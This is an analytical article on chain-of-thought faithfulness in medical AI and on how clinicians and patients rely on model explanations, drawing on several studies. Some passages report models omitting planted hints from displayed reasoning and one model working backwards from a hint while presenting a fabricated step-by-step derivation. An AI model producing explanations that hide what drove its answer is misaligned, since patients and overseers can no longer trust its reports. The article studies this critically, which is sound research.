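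They define necessity as the share of steps whose removal changes the answer, and sufficiency as the share of steps that lead to the original answer when the model sees only that step with the question. They combine the two in one score:

score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

Suppose a chain has six steps. Removing either of two steps changes the answer, so necessity is 2/6. One step is enough by itself to produce the answer, so sufficiency is 1/6. The score is necessity times one minus sufficiency, or 0.33 × 0.83, which is about 0.28. A score near 1 means that the model needed nearly every step and could not reach the answer from any single one.

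They also measured how much accuracy improved when the model wrote out its reasoning, which gives three categories:

| | Writing out the reasoning adds more than 20 points of accuracy | Removing a step changes the answer more than 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | Yes | Yes |
| Scaffolding | Yes | No |
| Decorative | No | No |

Scaffolding is the useful addition because it describes written reasoning that improves a model's answers even though no particular step determines them. The open model GPT-OSS-120B appears to fit this description on MedQA. It was 76 points more accurate when it reasoned in writing, yet removing a step changed its answer only about 1% of the time. A patient would have good reason to prefer the answer that came with reasoning, but not to assume that any one sentence in it determined the answer.

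Claude Opus 4.6 also depended little on individual reasoning steps. Across 486 medical questions, removing a step changed its answer 1.7% of the time, and a single step was enough 88.9% of the time.

A figure like this can be low because the other evidence is enough to support the diagnosis, as one of the researchers' examples shows. A 61-year-old man develops kidney failure and a mottled, net-like rash on his feet two weeks after doctors passed a catheter into his heart. He also has a raised count of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell. Claude diagnosed cholesterol embolization, in which debris from an artery wall blocks smaller vessels. They point out that deleting the step about eosinophils would almost never change Claude's answer. It shouldn't change a doctor's answer either, because the procedure, the rash and the kidney failure already make a strong case.

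Basu and Chakraborty anticipate this objection. They argue that if a model has k independent lines of reasoning, each enough by itself, removing one step can change the answer at most 1/k of the time. On a test that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, removing a step changed GPT-5.4's answer 0.1% of the time, which would imply an absurd 1,000 lines of reasoning.

The argument fails because 1/k is only an upper limit. A very low figure is compatible with just two good, independent arguments for the same diagnosis, because removing a step from one leaves the other intact, so the answer never changes and necessity is zero. The model's input also included the full question in every test, so it could solve the problem again whatever the researchers had removed.

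### Doubtful high scores

The highest scores in the same study are also questionable. Basu and Chakraborty report that OpenAI's o4-mini reasons genuinely on five of the six tasks, with necessity between 74% and 88%. They attribute this to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. DeepSeek-R1 showed a similar pattern in mathematics.

On the film reviews, though, o4-mini recovered its original answer from a single step only 1.6% of the time, and reordering the sentences changed its answer 91% of the time. The task has two possible answers, so guessing alone would have matched the original about half the time, and the model could still read the review. More likely, many of its replies contained no answer the software could read, and the software counted these as changes.

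Gemini 2.5 Pro's medical result raises a similar doubt. Its necessity on MedQA was high, at 65%, but its accuracy was only 42%, whereas Afolabi and colleagues measured an accuracy of 87% to 89% for the same model on questions from the same collection. Basu and Chakraborty attribute the low accuracy to genuine mistakes by the model. However, they had already seen high necessity and low accuracy together in a test on news topics, where their software had misread Claude's answers. Fixing that fault raised Claude's accuracy from 27% to 86% and lowered its necessity from 73% to 3.5%.

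The claim about reinforcement learning therefore needs an independent check. Even if the published figures are accurate, they support it less strongly in medicine, where o4-mini's necessity was 24%. Xu and colleagues studied two small reasoning models and concluded that such training made the reasoning text longer without making the answer depend on it.

Asking a model to be more faithful does not seem to help much. When Basu and Chakraborty told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary, it wrote more steps, but necessity was 15.4%, compared with 14.1% under the ordinary prompt. Xu and colleagues instructed GPT-4o mini to make sure its answer followed from its reasoning, but the model responded to their edits much as it had before.

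The type of problem made more difference. Basu and Chakraborty wrote artificial reviews that mixed praise with criticism. On these, three models that otherwise showed low necessity reached 28% to 35%, compared with 3% to 18% on reviews with a single clear signal. Exam questions tend to point to one diagnosis, while real patients often have symptoms that suggest different ones. A model may depend more on its written reasoning in those cases, but none of these studies tested them.

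### Reasoning the user never sees

Several commercial models work through a question in hidden text before writing the explanation that the user reads. Afolabi and colleagues examined only the short explanation, so GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro may have mentioned the hint in their hidden text. Claude Opus 4.1 doesn't write hidden reasoning unless a developer switches it on, so its displayed explanation was probably the only reasoning it wrote. This difference may account for part of Claude's better record.

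An admission in the model's full chain of thought doesn't help a patient who can't see it. For her purposes, the displayed explanation was unfaithful whether or not the full chain of thought contained that admission. The experiment can't show whether the fault lies in the full chain of thought or in the short version written for the user.

Tests on fuller chains suggest that the omission often starts in the chain itself. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Chen and colleagues found a planted answer acknowledged in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning about 25% of the time and in DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. In another study the paper cites, the rate of mentioning hints was 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and only 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which does not have the same reasoning training. The two figures for R1 show how much the result depends on the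 hints and questions used.

Hidden reasoning also weakens edit tests. If researchers delete a sentence from the displayed explanation and ask again, the model can recover the missing point in its hidden reasoning before it answers.

### A correlation between good diagnoses and good explanations

In the Johannesburg study of 300 inpatients, Bassett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between the models' diagnosis and reasoning scores. They argued that this rules out superficial pattern matching.

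The correlation is evidence against the possibility that the models often reach the right diagnosis and then justify it with nonsense. It can't show whether the reasoning or the diagnosis came first. A correct diagnosis is easy to justify because the patient's findings support it, while justifying a wrong one requires stretching some findings and ignoring others. Good reasoning scores would therefore accompany good diagnoses even if the model had determined every diagnosis before generating any text.

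Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model recognises the disease in 70 of 100 cases because they resemble cases in its training data. It then writes a textbook justification for each, and the markers give it 5 out of 5 for both the diagnosis and the reasoning. In the other 30 cases it picks the wrong disease, defends it poorly and gets 2 for each. The diagnosis and reasoning scores correlate perfectly, although the reasoning did not produce any of the diagnoses.

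The marking can further strengthen the link between reasoning scores and correct diagnoses, because a marker who can see that the diagnosis is right may be more generous about the reasoning. Language models did most of the marking in this study. Testing whether the reasoning affected the diagnosis would have required changing the reasoning and checking whether the diagnosis changed too.

### Whether a chain of thought counts as an explanation

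Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought should not count as an explanation of a model's behaviour unless other evidence supports it. They set four conditions for a faithful one:

- The steps are relevant, so that replacing one with its opposite would affect the conclusion.
- The conclusion depends on the steps and did not come from some other source.
- The account is complete enough to include every factor that was critical to the answer.
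- The reasoning is sound by the standards of the field, although they apply this condition less strictly because a model can also reason badly.

They worry about how researchers use these texts. In a sample of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, they judged that 21.7% made a central claim that would fail if the chain of thought were not a true account of the model's reasoning. They judged the same of 14 of the 35 medical papers (40%).

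Defenders of displayed reasoning object that hint tests set the wrong standard. Barez and colleagues cite Zaman and Srivastava's warning that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness. An explanation can omit a hint and still describe reasoning that the model used. For example, a model might consider option B first because of the hint, then work through the symptoms and accept B because they support it. Its written steps would be incomplete, but they would still have influenced the answer.

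Barez and colleagues accept part of this, since they don't expect a chain of thought to describe every internal calculation, but they argue that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is still dangerous. They also describe a case in which a model received a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4, and produced what looked like a step-by-step derivation of 4. Researchers traced the model's internal activity and found that it had worked backwards from the hint and chosen an intermediate value to fit.

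Researchers have not published a comparable trace for the medical hints, so GPT-5 may have been doing either. But wrong hints cut its accuracy from 91% to 26%, so if it did work through the symptoms after reading the hint, that work rarely stopped it from accepting a wrong answer. An explanation that omits such a strong influence fails the completeness condition, even if the remaining steps are sincere, and a patient would need to know about that influence.

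Another defence is that models sometimes can't solve a hard problem without writing out the steps. The text is then part of the calculation, so the answer has to depend on it. Barez and colleagues accept that this happens and recommend judging faithfulness task by task. The evidence from mixed film reviews supports this, as does the large benefit that GPT-OSS-120B got from writing out its reasoning. However, the benefit alone doesn't show that the content of the reasoning caused it. In other experiments they cite, models improved when they produced meaningless filler such as rows of dots, apparently because the extra text let them do more computation.

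The most practical defence of displayed reasoning is that a doctor can check it against the patient even if it did not produce the diagnosis. Barez and colleagues describe a model that copies a correct diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and justifies it with textbook medicine. They agree that the justification has value, but warn that it can hide systematic errors that people can find only by examining how the model reached its answer.

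## What clinicians do with a model's reasoning

Checking a model's explanation against the patient helps a doctor only if it leads her to accept more of the correct advice or reject more of the wrong advice. Most trials can't show whether it does, because they compare doctors who have a model with doctors who don't. A 2026 radiology experiment comes closer because it gave doctors one model's advice in several formats.

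### Three formats for the same radiologists' task

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) showed 101 US radiologists 20 cases each from a picture quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a description of about 55 words and one or two CT or MRI scans. The radiologists typed their diagnoses in their own words, which produced 2,020 assessments.

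The researchers randomly assigned 24 of the radiologists to work without a model. The others saw advice from GPT-4, with any mistakes left in. Of these, 24 saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, 30 saw a differential of five conditions with a short justification for each, and 23 saw a single diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation.

| Format | Advice correct | Gain over no support, in points (95% interval) | Accepted correct advice | Overrode wrong advice |
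|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81.2–90.1% | 69.4–75.0% |
| Differential (first suggestion) | 65% | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75.0–87.7% | 20.0–36.7% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 90.8–94.0% | 69.6% |

The last two columns give ranges because the researchers reported cases with a correct explanation separately from cases with a faulty one. Only the step-by-step group did significantly better than the radiologists without a model. It also beat the bare-diagnosis group by 7.2 points and the differential group by 9.7.

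Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors. Their figures support this only when the comparison is with radiologists who saw a differential diagnosis. Compared with radiologists who saw a bare diagnosis, those who saw a step-by-step explanation overrode wrong advice about as often and accepted correct advice somewhat more often.

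They also accepted a correct diagnosis about as often when the steps contained a mistake (94.0%) as when the steps were right (90.8%). Some may have noticed the mistake but agreed with the diagnosis because the scan supported it. But the result provides no evidence that faulty reasoning made them less likely to accept a correct diagnosis.

When the model's first suggestion was wrong, radiologists in the differential group still gave it as their own diagnosis in 63% to 80% of assessments. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five named conditions feels complete, so doctors stop looking for others. This can't fully explain the errors, because the correct diagnosis was second on the list in three of the seven cases where the first suggestion was wrong.

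The measure may exaggerate the problem because it counts every match with the model as acceptance, including matches by radiologists who would have made the same mistake alone. The model also made mistakes on different cases in different formats, and some mistakes are more tempting than others.

The labels for the formats can also mislead. The "bare" diagnosis averaged 63 words and sometimes included a brief rationale, while the step-by-step text averaged 189 words. Spitzer and colleagues call the step-by-step text a chain of thought, but in their published example it names the diagnosis in the first sentence and then lists the findings that support it. Its usefulness to radiologists is therefore not evidence that it faithfully reflects how the model reached the diagnosis.

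### Better reasoning or better advice

In the experiment, the formats with more accurate advice produced larger gains. The step-by-step text was right in 16 of the 20 cases, the bare diagnosis in 15, and the first item of the differential in 13. Radiologists who saw the steps may have done better simply because the model gave them the right answer more often.

The printed example shows how this happened. A 59-year-old woman had a painful right eye that had been blind for years, a mass in the eye socket and growths in her liver. She had a uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts in the pigmented layer of the eye. The step-by-step text gave the diagnosis as a melanoma of the eye that had spread. The differential listed "metastatic carcinoma" first among five conditions and left out melanoma, so the two groups of radiologists received different advice as well as different formats.

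With only 20 cases, a single case can substantially change the average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that radiologists diagnose a difficult case correctly 30% of the time after wrong advice and 90% of the time after right advice. One more case with right advice would then raise their average by 3 points (60 divided by 20). The extra correct case would account for 3 of the 7.2 points between the step-by-step and bare formats, and three extra cases would account for 9 of the 9.7 points between the step-by-step format and the differential. The 9-point estimate is probably too high, because the differential often listed the correct diagnosis further down.

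Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this problem in two ways. One was a statistical model that adjusts for whether the diagnosis and the explanation were correct. After this adjustment, the odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step explanations as with a bare diagnosis (95% interval 1.1 to 2.5), and about 2.8 times as high as with a differential diagnosis. This supports an effect of format. However, the adjustment does not account for how difficult each case was or how tempting the wrong answer was. Each format also had only four to seven cases with wrong advice, so one or two unusual cases could produce much of the difference.

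The other analysis kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. Radiologists without a model diagnosed 77.6% of these correctly, compared with 89.6% for those shown the bare diagnosis, 95.8% for those shown the differential and 94.0% for those shown the step-by-step explanation. The advantage of step-by-step explanations was no longer significant. The researchers correctly object that this restriction removes the cases where support made the most difference, but those are also the cases where the formats gave different advice.

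The percentages in the restricted analysis are consistent with a set of only eight cases, and scores this high suggest that the model was right in all of them. If so, the analysis compares how well radiologists use correct advice and can't show whether the model's reasoning helps them reject incorrect advice.

In a further check that adjusted for the time radiologists took, the length of their answers and the length of the model's text, the gain from step-by-step explanations fell from 12.2 points to 4.6 (95% interval 1.0 to 8.1). This adjustment may understate the gain, because an explanation could work partly by making a doctor spend longer on the case.

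A cleaner experiment would keep the diagnosis the same while varying the format. For each case, the researchers would choose one correct and one wrong diagnosis and write up both in every format, so that two radiologists could see the same diagnosis, one with the reasoning steps and one without. They would record each radiologist's own diagnosis first and include enough wrong advice to measure how often radiologists reject it. Another group could receive text of the same length that only repeats the case description, to test whether the content of the steps matters.

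Spitzer and colleagues recommend having each radiologist work with several formats. That would account for chance differences in skill between groups of 23 to 30 people, but the accuracy of the advice would still differ between formats unless the researchers also kept the diagnoses the same.

The radiologists might have scored higher by deferring to GPT-4 completely, since the early 2024 version used in the experiment was more accurate alone than every group of radiologists. When the model is more accurate than its readers, a format that only makes them more likely to accept its answers will look good on average. The study did not measure how much harm the remaining errors would have done.

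### Advice with planted errors

Researchers can control how often the advice is wrong by writing the errors themselves. Qazi and colleagues did this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

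Each physician had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as ordinary reference sources. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the vignettes. The trial's registration, reproduced by MedPath, describes these as subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify.

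| | Error-free advice | Flawed advice in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The reasoning score covers the differential, the evidence for and against each condition, and the proposed next steps.

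These averages understate the loss on the vignettes with flawed advice. Both groups received sound advice on the other three, so nearly all of the difference between the groups should come from the flawed ones. The loss on those would then be about twice the average, or roughly 28 points on the reasoning score and 37 on the first-choice diagnosis.

Participants could choose whether to use the recommendations, and about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors. Leaving the choice to physicians offers little protection against errors like these, because they decide whether to look at the advice before they know if it is any good, and once they have read it, they need to recognise the error.

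The training did not prevent the loss either, but the trial included no untrained physicians, so it can't show how much worse they would have done. It also had no group without AI, so it can show how bad advice compared with good advice but not whether bad advice was worse than none. Both groups saw recommendations in the same form, so the trial doesn't isolate what the explanation contributed to the physicians' mistakes.

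Wrong suggestions can mislead specialists just as easily, even without a written explanation. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms by how suspicious they looked. They believed the suggested categories came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Among inexperienced readers, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

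In a 2023 study of explanations, Jabbour and colleagues gave hospital clinicians predictions from deliberately biased models. The predictions made the clinicians less accurate, and adding image explanations, which highlighted the parts of an X-ray that had influenced the prediction, did not significantly reduce the harm.

### Access to a model

Other trials leave the model's advice unchanged and compare doctors who can consult it with doctors who can't. The best-known, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), tested 50 US physicians. The median score was 76% for those with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who had only conventional resources.

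A later trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, had a very different result. Physicians with access to a model scored 71.4%, against 42.6% for those without, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. Again the model alone did better than the physicians who used it, by 11.5 points.

The Pakistani researchers trained both groups, so the 27.5-point difference measures the effect of access to the model, not of training, although they present it as evidence that doctors need AI training. A simpler explanation for the difference between the trials is that the Pakistani physicians without a model scored much lower than their counterparts in the other trial, which left more room for improvement. The trials also had different participants and possibly different cases, so training may still have contributed.

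### Results from working clinics

Vignettes give a doctor all the facts and time to think about them. The largest studies in real clinics come from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi that built a tool called AI Consult. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. AI Consult reads what the clinician types into the patient's record, comments on it, and shows a green, yellow or red signal for how serious the problem is.

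*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom et al., 2025) reports that, across 39,849 visits, clinicians with an AI tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. All the surveyed clinicians who had the tool said it improved their care. Penda ran the study in partnership with OpenAI, which supplies the underlying model. Reviewers counted the errors using patients' records.

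A randomized trial in the same chain then measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported it in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (June 2026). The trial included 103 clinical officers, 52 of whom had the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or having a missed diagnosis.

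Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician did not. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. They had planned for a tool that would halve the failure rate, and they can rule out a benefit that large more confidently than a small one.

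Expert reviewers of 2,000 records preferred the notes written with the tool, which had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), a press release from one of the research centres involved, bases its headline on this result. However, clinicians could copy the software's suggested text into the record, so some of the improvement may be in how the notes were written. Specific decisions changed much less, with no clear difference in the correct use of antibiotics or in new diagnoses of high blood pressure.

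The trial also recorded how clinicians responded to the tool's most serious warnings. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of the clinicians' responses unjustified.

Clinicians fully followed an alert only 195 times, so at least 521 of the 716 unjustified responses came from clinicians who followed the advice partly or not at all. Few alerts were unsafe, so most of these clinicians must have been neglecting good advice. In the vignettes with planted errors, the problem was instead that physicians followed bad advice.

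### When the record improves but the care may not

Reviewers who see only the record can't know what the clinician failed to notice or write down. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) avoided this limitation at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers, who train for three years, examined 660 patients, drafted a care plan for each, and could revise it after receiving comments from a language model. A physician examined the same patient independently, provided the actual treatment, and later compared the two versions of the plan without knowing which one the model had influenced.

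In response to the comments, the health workers changed the diagnosis in 41% of cases and the prescriptions in 54%, and they reported that the feedback was helpful. Academic physicians who read a sample of the notes rated the revised plans higher than the unrevised ones. But the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and the revised plans were no closer to the physicians' own plans. The 491 visits in this comparison exclude an early period when a software error always put the unrevised plan first.

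Laboratory tests provided an objective check. After reading the model's comments, health workers dropped some malaria tests that would have been negative, but added tests for urinary infections and anaemia that came back negative. They did not detect significantly more cases of the three conditions.

This study comes closest to measuring appropriate reliance in a real clinic, because it recorded what each health worker planned before seeing the advice. The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient. Its test and prescription recommendations were about equally likely to move the plan toward the physician's or away from it. Health workers followed about a third of all recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's. The researchers had told them that the feedback might be wrong and that they should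 adopt only what they agreed with.

Part of the problem was that the model could comment only on what the health worker had written. When the researchers gave it the symptoms the physician had noted, its feedback improved, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the two sets of plans.

The Nigerian results cast some doubt on the reductions in error at Penda, which were also based on reviews of records. They don't refute those reductions, because Penda's tool, staff and patients were different, and a physician's plan is an imperfect standard for judging a health worker's. But clinicians can clearly be satisfied and write better notes without any improvement that a doctor at the bedside can see.

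*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao et al., 2026) looked for signs that physicians in a hospital trial were copying a model's assessments. It compared the notes of physicians whose patients had used a chatbot before the appointment with those of physicians whose patients had not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and they did not differ significantly in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. The researchers take this as evidence that the physicians did not simply adopt the model's conclusions. But physicians who ignored the model would have produced the same result, so it doesn't show that they weighed its advice.

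None of these clinic studies compared advice with and without the model's reasoning. They show what happens when a consultation includes a model, but not whether a clinic should display the model's explanations.

### Why the trials seem to disagree

Much of the apparent conflict disappears once the trials are compared on how good the doctors were without help and how often the advice was right. Let b be the share of cases doctors get right alone, and p the share in which the model is right. Let g be the chance that a doctor who would have been wrong accepts correct advice, and h the chance that a doctor who would have been right gives in to wrong advice. If doctors are equally good at the cases the model gets right and the cases it gets wrong, then

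change in accuracy = p(1 − b)g − (1 − p)bh

The first part is what doctors gain from correct advice, and the second is what they lose from wrong advice. In the following invented example, doctors always treat advice in the same way, with g at 70% and h at 30%.

| Doctors right alone | Model right | Gain from right advice | Loss from wrong advice | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 22.4 points | 3.6 points | +18.8 points |
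| 90% | 80% | 5.6 points | 5.4 points | +0.2 points |
| 60% | 50% | 14.0 points | 9.0 points | +5.0 points |
| 90% | 50% | 3.5 points | 13.5 points | −10.0 points |

Four trials of these doctors would show a large benefit, no effect, a small benefit and serious harm, even though the doctors were equally trusting in all four. The trial by Goh and colleagues resembles the second row because its physicians already scored well, while the Pakistani trial of access is closer to the first. Qazi and colleagues gave one group wrong advice in half the cases, as in the last two rows. An explanation can change g and h, but not b or p.

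Errors that researchers plant in a model's advice can lower doctors' accuracy more than the model's natural mistakes do. Natural mistakes probably fall mostly on hard cases, which many doctors would also get wrong on their own, so accepting the advice lowers their accuracy only a little. Researchers can plant an error in a case that most doctors would have solved, where accepting it does much more harm. Planted errors therefore show how far bad advice can mislead a doctor, but multiplying the resulting drop in accuracy by a real model's error rate would probably overstate the harm.

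Expertise affects both how much a doctor needs advice and how well she can check it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites findings that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong advice more often, and that people defer more when advice is harder to verify. A radiologist can look for a suggested tumour on the scan, but a health worker in Kano who reads that a patient may have a urinary infection has to know which symptoms to ask about next.

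The format of the advice still matters when the reader is an expert, at least in radiology. Spitzer and colleagues found that, among specialists working on cases from their own field, step-by-step explanations raised accuracy by 13 points over no support, while the differential brought no significant gain. The same difference in the accuracy of the advice affects this comparison.

Working conditions may explain why the Kenyan clinicians left so much good advice unused. The physicians in the flawed-advice trial had an average of 12.5 minutes for each written case. In the Kenyan trial, the median consultation lasted 11 minutes, including time spent talking to the patient, and the advice arrived while the clinician was still filling in the record. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 simulation study, points out that most randomized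 evidence comes from fixed written cases. Physicians in that study received spoken suggestions while they were still questioning the patient, and the researchers still saw a sign of over-reliance.

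## What patients do with a model's reasoning

A doctor who doubts a model's explanation can compare it with what she knows about the disease, but most patients know much less. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how much this difference matters by giving 623 people without medical training, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students a tool that diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. The lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI, described the published version in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The main figures for lay people in that account match those in the preprint, which is more detailed.

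### Four ways to present the same prediction

Lay participants first took a short lesson in the ABCDE rule, which tells people to check a mole's asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution over time. Each participant then looked at photographs of 12 moles and decided for each photograph whether the mole was harmless or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Half the photographs in the collection showed melanomas, and half showed dark skin.

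An image classifier, a program trained to sort pictures, made a prediction for each mole. The researchers chose the photographs so that it was always right about ten of the 12 and wrong about two, an accuracy of 83.3%. They randomly assigned each participant to one of four formats:

- the prediction with the classifier's confidence in it
- a heat map of the areas that had most influenced the prediction
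- three photographs of other moles with the same diagnosis
- a short written explanation

GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, wrote the explanations but did not make the diagnoses. The researchers sent it each photograph with the classifier's diagnosis, right or wrong, and told it to explain the reason for that diagnosis. It had no information about how the classifier had reached the diagnosis. The experiment therefore tested how people respond to a plausible justification written afterwards, not to a record of the classifier's reasoning. The researchers also told GPT-4V to list only criteria it was certain of, and they acknowledge that their prompt may have made the explanations sound more confident.

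### Larger gains and larger losses

Without help, lay participants classified 69.7% of the moles correctly. With the tool they reached 75.8%. Every format raised accuracy when the prediction was right and lowered it when the prediction was wrong:

| Change in accuracy, in points | Prediction right | Prediction wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
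| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation produced the highest average accuracy, but it also lowered accuracy the most when the tool was wrong. Over 12 moles, it added about 1.3 correct answers on the 10 the tool got right (10 × 0.134) and removed about 0.4 on the 2 it got wrong (2 × 0.211). The average shows only the net gain of 0.9. A patient whose mole the tool gets wrong doesn't benefit from the gains on other people's moles.

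Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the senior researchers, says in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (MIT News) that wrong predictions hurt performance more than right ones helped it. Part of the reason is that participants were already right about most of the moles. If they were equally good at both sets of photographs before they saw the tool, right advice could add at most about 30 points and wrong advice could remove at most about 70. The net effects can then be restated as shares of what was possible:

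| | Share of possible gain from right advice | Share of possible loss from wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | 28% | 21% |
| Written explanation | 44% | 30% |

Both shares are about 1.5 times as large with the written explanation. The explanation made people more willing to follow the tool but hardly improved their judgment of when to do so.

This pattern is better supported than any single figure. The written explanation did not differ significantly from the bare prediction in cases the model got right, in cases it got wrong, or on average. But the gap between right and wrong cases was significantly larger with the explanation (34.5 points) than with the bare prediction (23.2 points).

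Almost all the average benefit came from harmless moles. Across the four formats, the tool raised accuracy by 11.1 points for harmless moles but by only 0.5 points for melanomas, which is indistinguishable from zero. This would save some people an unnecessary appointment but would not help people recognise more cancers. The small average for melanomas may also combine cases in which the tool alerted someone to a cancer with cases in which it falsely reassured someone.

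### How accurate the tool has to be

Whether an explanation raises average accuracy depends on how often the tool is right. Let p be that share. Compared with the bare prediction, the written explanation gains 4.8 more points when the tool is right (13.4 − 8.6) and loses 6.5 more points when it is wrong (21.1 − 14.6). Its advantage is therefore

4.8p − 6.5(1 − p)

which is zero when p = 6.5 / 11.3, or about 57.5%. The same method gives the effect of each format at other levels of accuracy:

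| Tool's accuracy | Prediction only | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | +7.4 points | +11.7 points |
| 83.3% (as in the experiment) | +4.7 points | +7.6 points |
| 75% | +2.8 points | +4.8 points |
| 57.5% | −1.3 points | −1.3 points |
| 48% | −3.5 points | −4.5 points |

These figures assume that how often the tool fails does not change how people respond to its right or wrong advice. That may not be true of someone who uses it every week and catches several mistakes. The assumption is more realistic for a patient who asks about one mole and has no chance to learn how reliable the tool is. The break-even point is also approximate, because it is calculated from differences that the experiment measured imprecisely.

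The bare prediction stops helping when the tool's accuracy falls below about 63%, and the written explanation stops helping below about 61%. At 57.5% accuracy, both formats do more harm than good. So if every mistake counts equally, the written explanation is the better choice whenever the tool is worth using. This is the study's best argument for showing patients an explanation.

But some mistakes may be more serious than others. Among 1,000 moles at the experiment's level of accuracy, people who see the explanation would judge about 40 more correctly when the tool is right and about 11 fewer correctly when it is wrong. The explanation then does more harm than good if the errors it causes are, on average, more than 3.7 times as serious as the errors it prevents. A missed melanoma could easily be that much worse than an unnecessary appointment. The reported losses combine missed melanomas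 with false alarms, so they don't show which format is safer.

An accuracy near the break-even point is also realistic. In the physicians' part of the study, the classifier that handled the four main diseases had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each type of case) of only 47.8% in testing. The researchers chose photographs on which it did much better, but a patient's photograph of an unfamiliar rash isn't selected this way.

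### Why weak explanations were convincing

Three dermatologists rated how correct the explanations were and how much they would help with a diagnosis. When the prediction was right but the explanation was poor, lay people still gained about 9 to 12 points more from written text than from a poor heat map or a poor set of similar photographs. This difference is significant in both the preprint's text and its tables, though the reported strength of evidence differs between them. According to Zewe, non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

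GPT-4V's explanations rarely described features that weren't there. In one case, the classifier mistook a dysplastic naevus, a mole that looks irregular but is not cancer, for a melanoma. GPT-4V's explanation included the sentence "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, but dysplastic naevi can also be asymmetrical, so it couldn't show which of the two was in the photograph.

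Participants had just learned to look for asymmetry, and the researchers had told GPT-4V to follow the same ABCDE rule, so a participant who checked its explanation against the lesson would have found that they matched. To reject the explanation, she would have needed to know how often harmless moles are also asymmetrical. That base rate was missing, like the rarity of the adrenal tumour in the earlier example.

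Xu and colleagues suggest that text is also easier to accept than the other formats because it already connects the features to the diagnosis, whereas people have to interpret a heat map or carefully compare a set of similar photographs. They also suggest that naming a feature, such as an irregular border, can change how people see an ambiguous picture. The experiment did not test either explanation separately.

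Written explanations also affected people's confidence. When the tool was wrong, lay people's confidence matched their accuracy less well with written explanations than with the other formats, and Zewe reports that they were more confident in their wrong answers. According to Columbia DBMI, a doctor could then have to find the real problem and also persuade the patient to give up a diagnosis she already believes. The experiment did not follow participants to appointments. In KFF's poll, about four in ten people who had used AI for a physical health question did not later see a provider about it, so doctors may never hear about many wrong beliefs.

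### Physicians and students on a harder task

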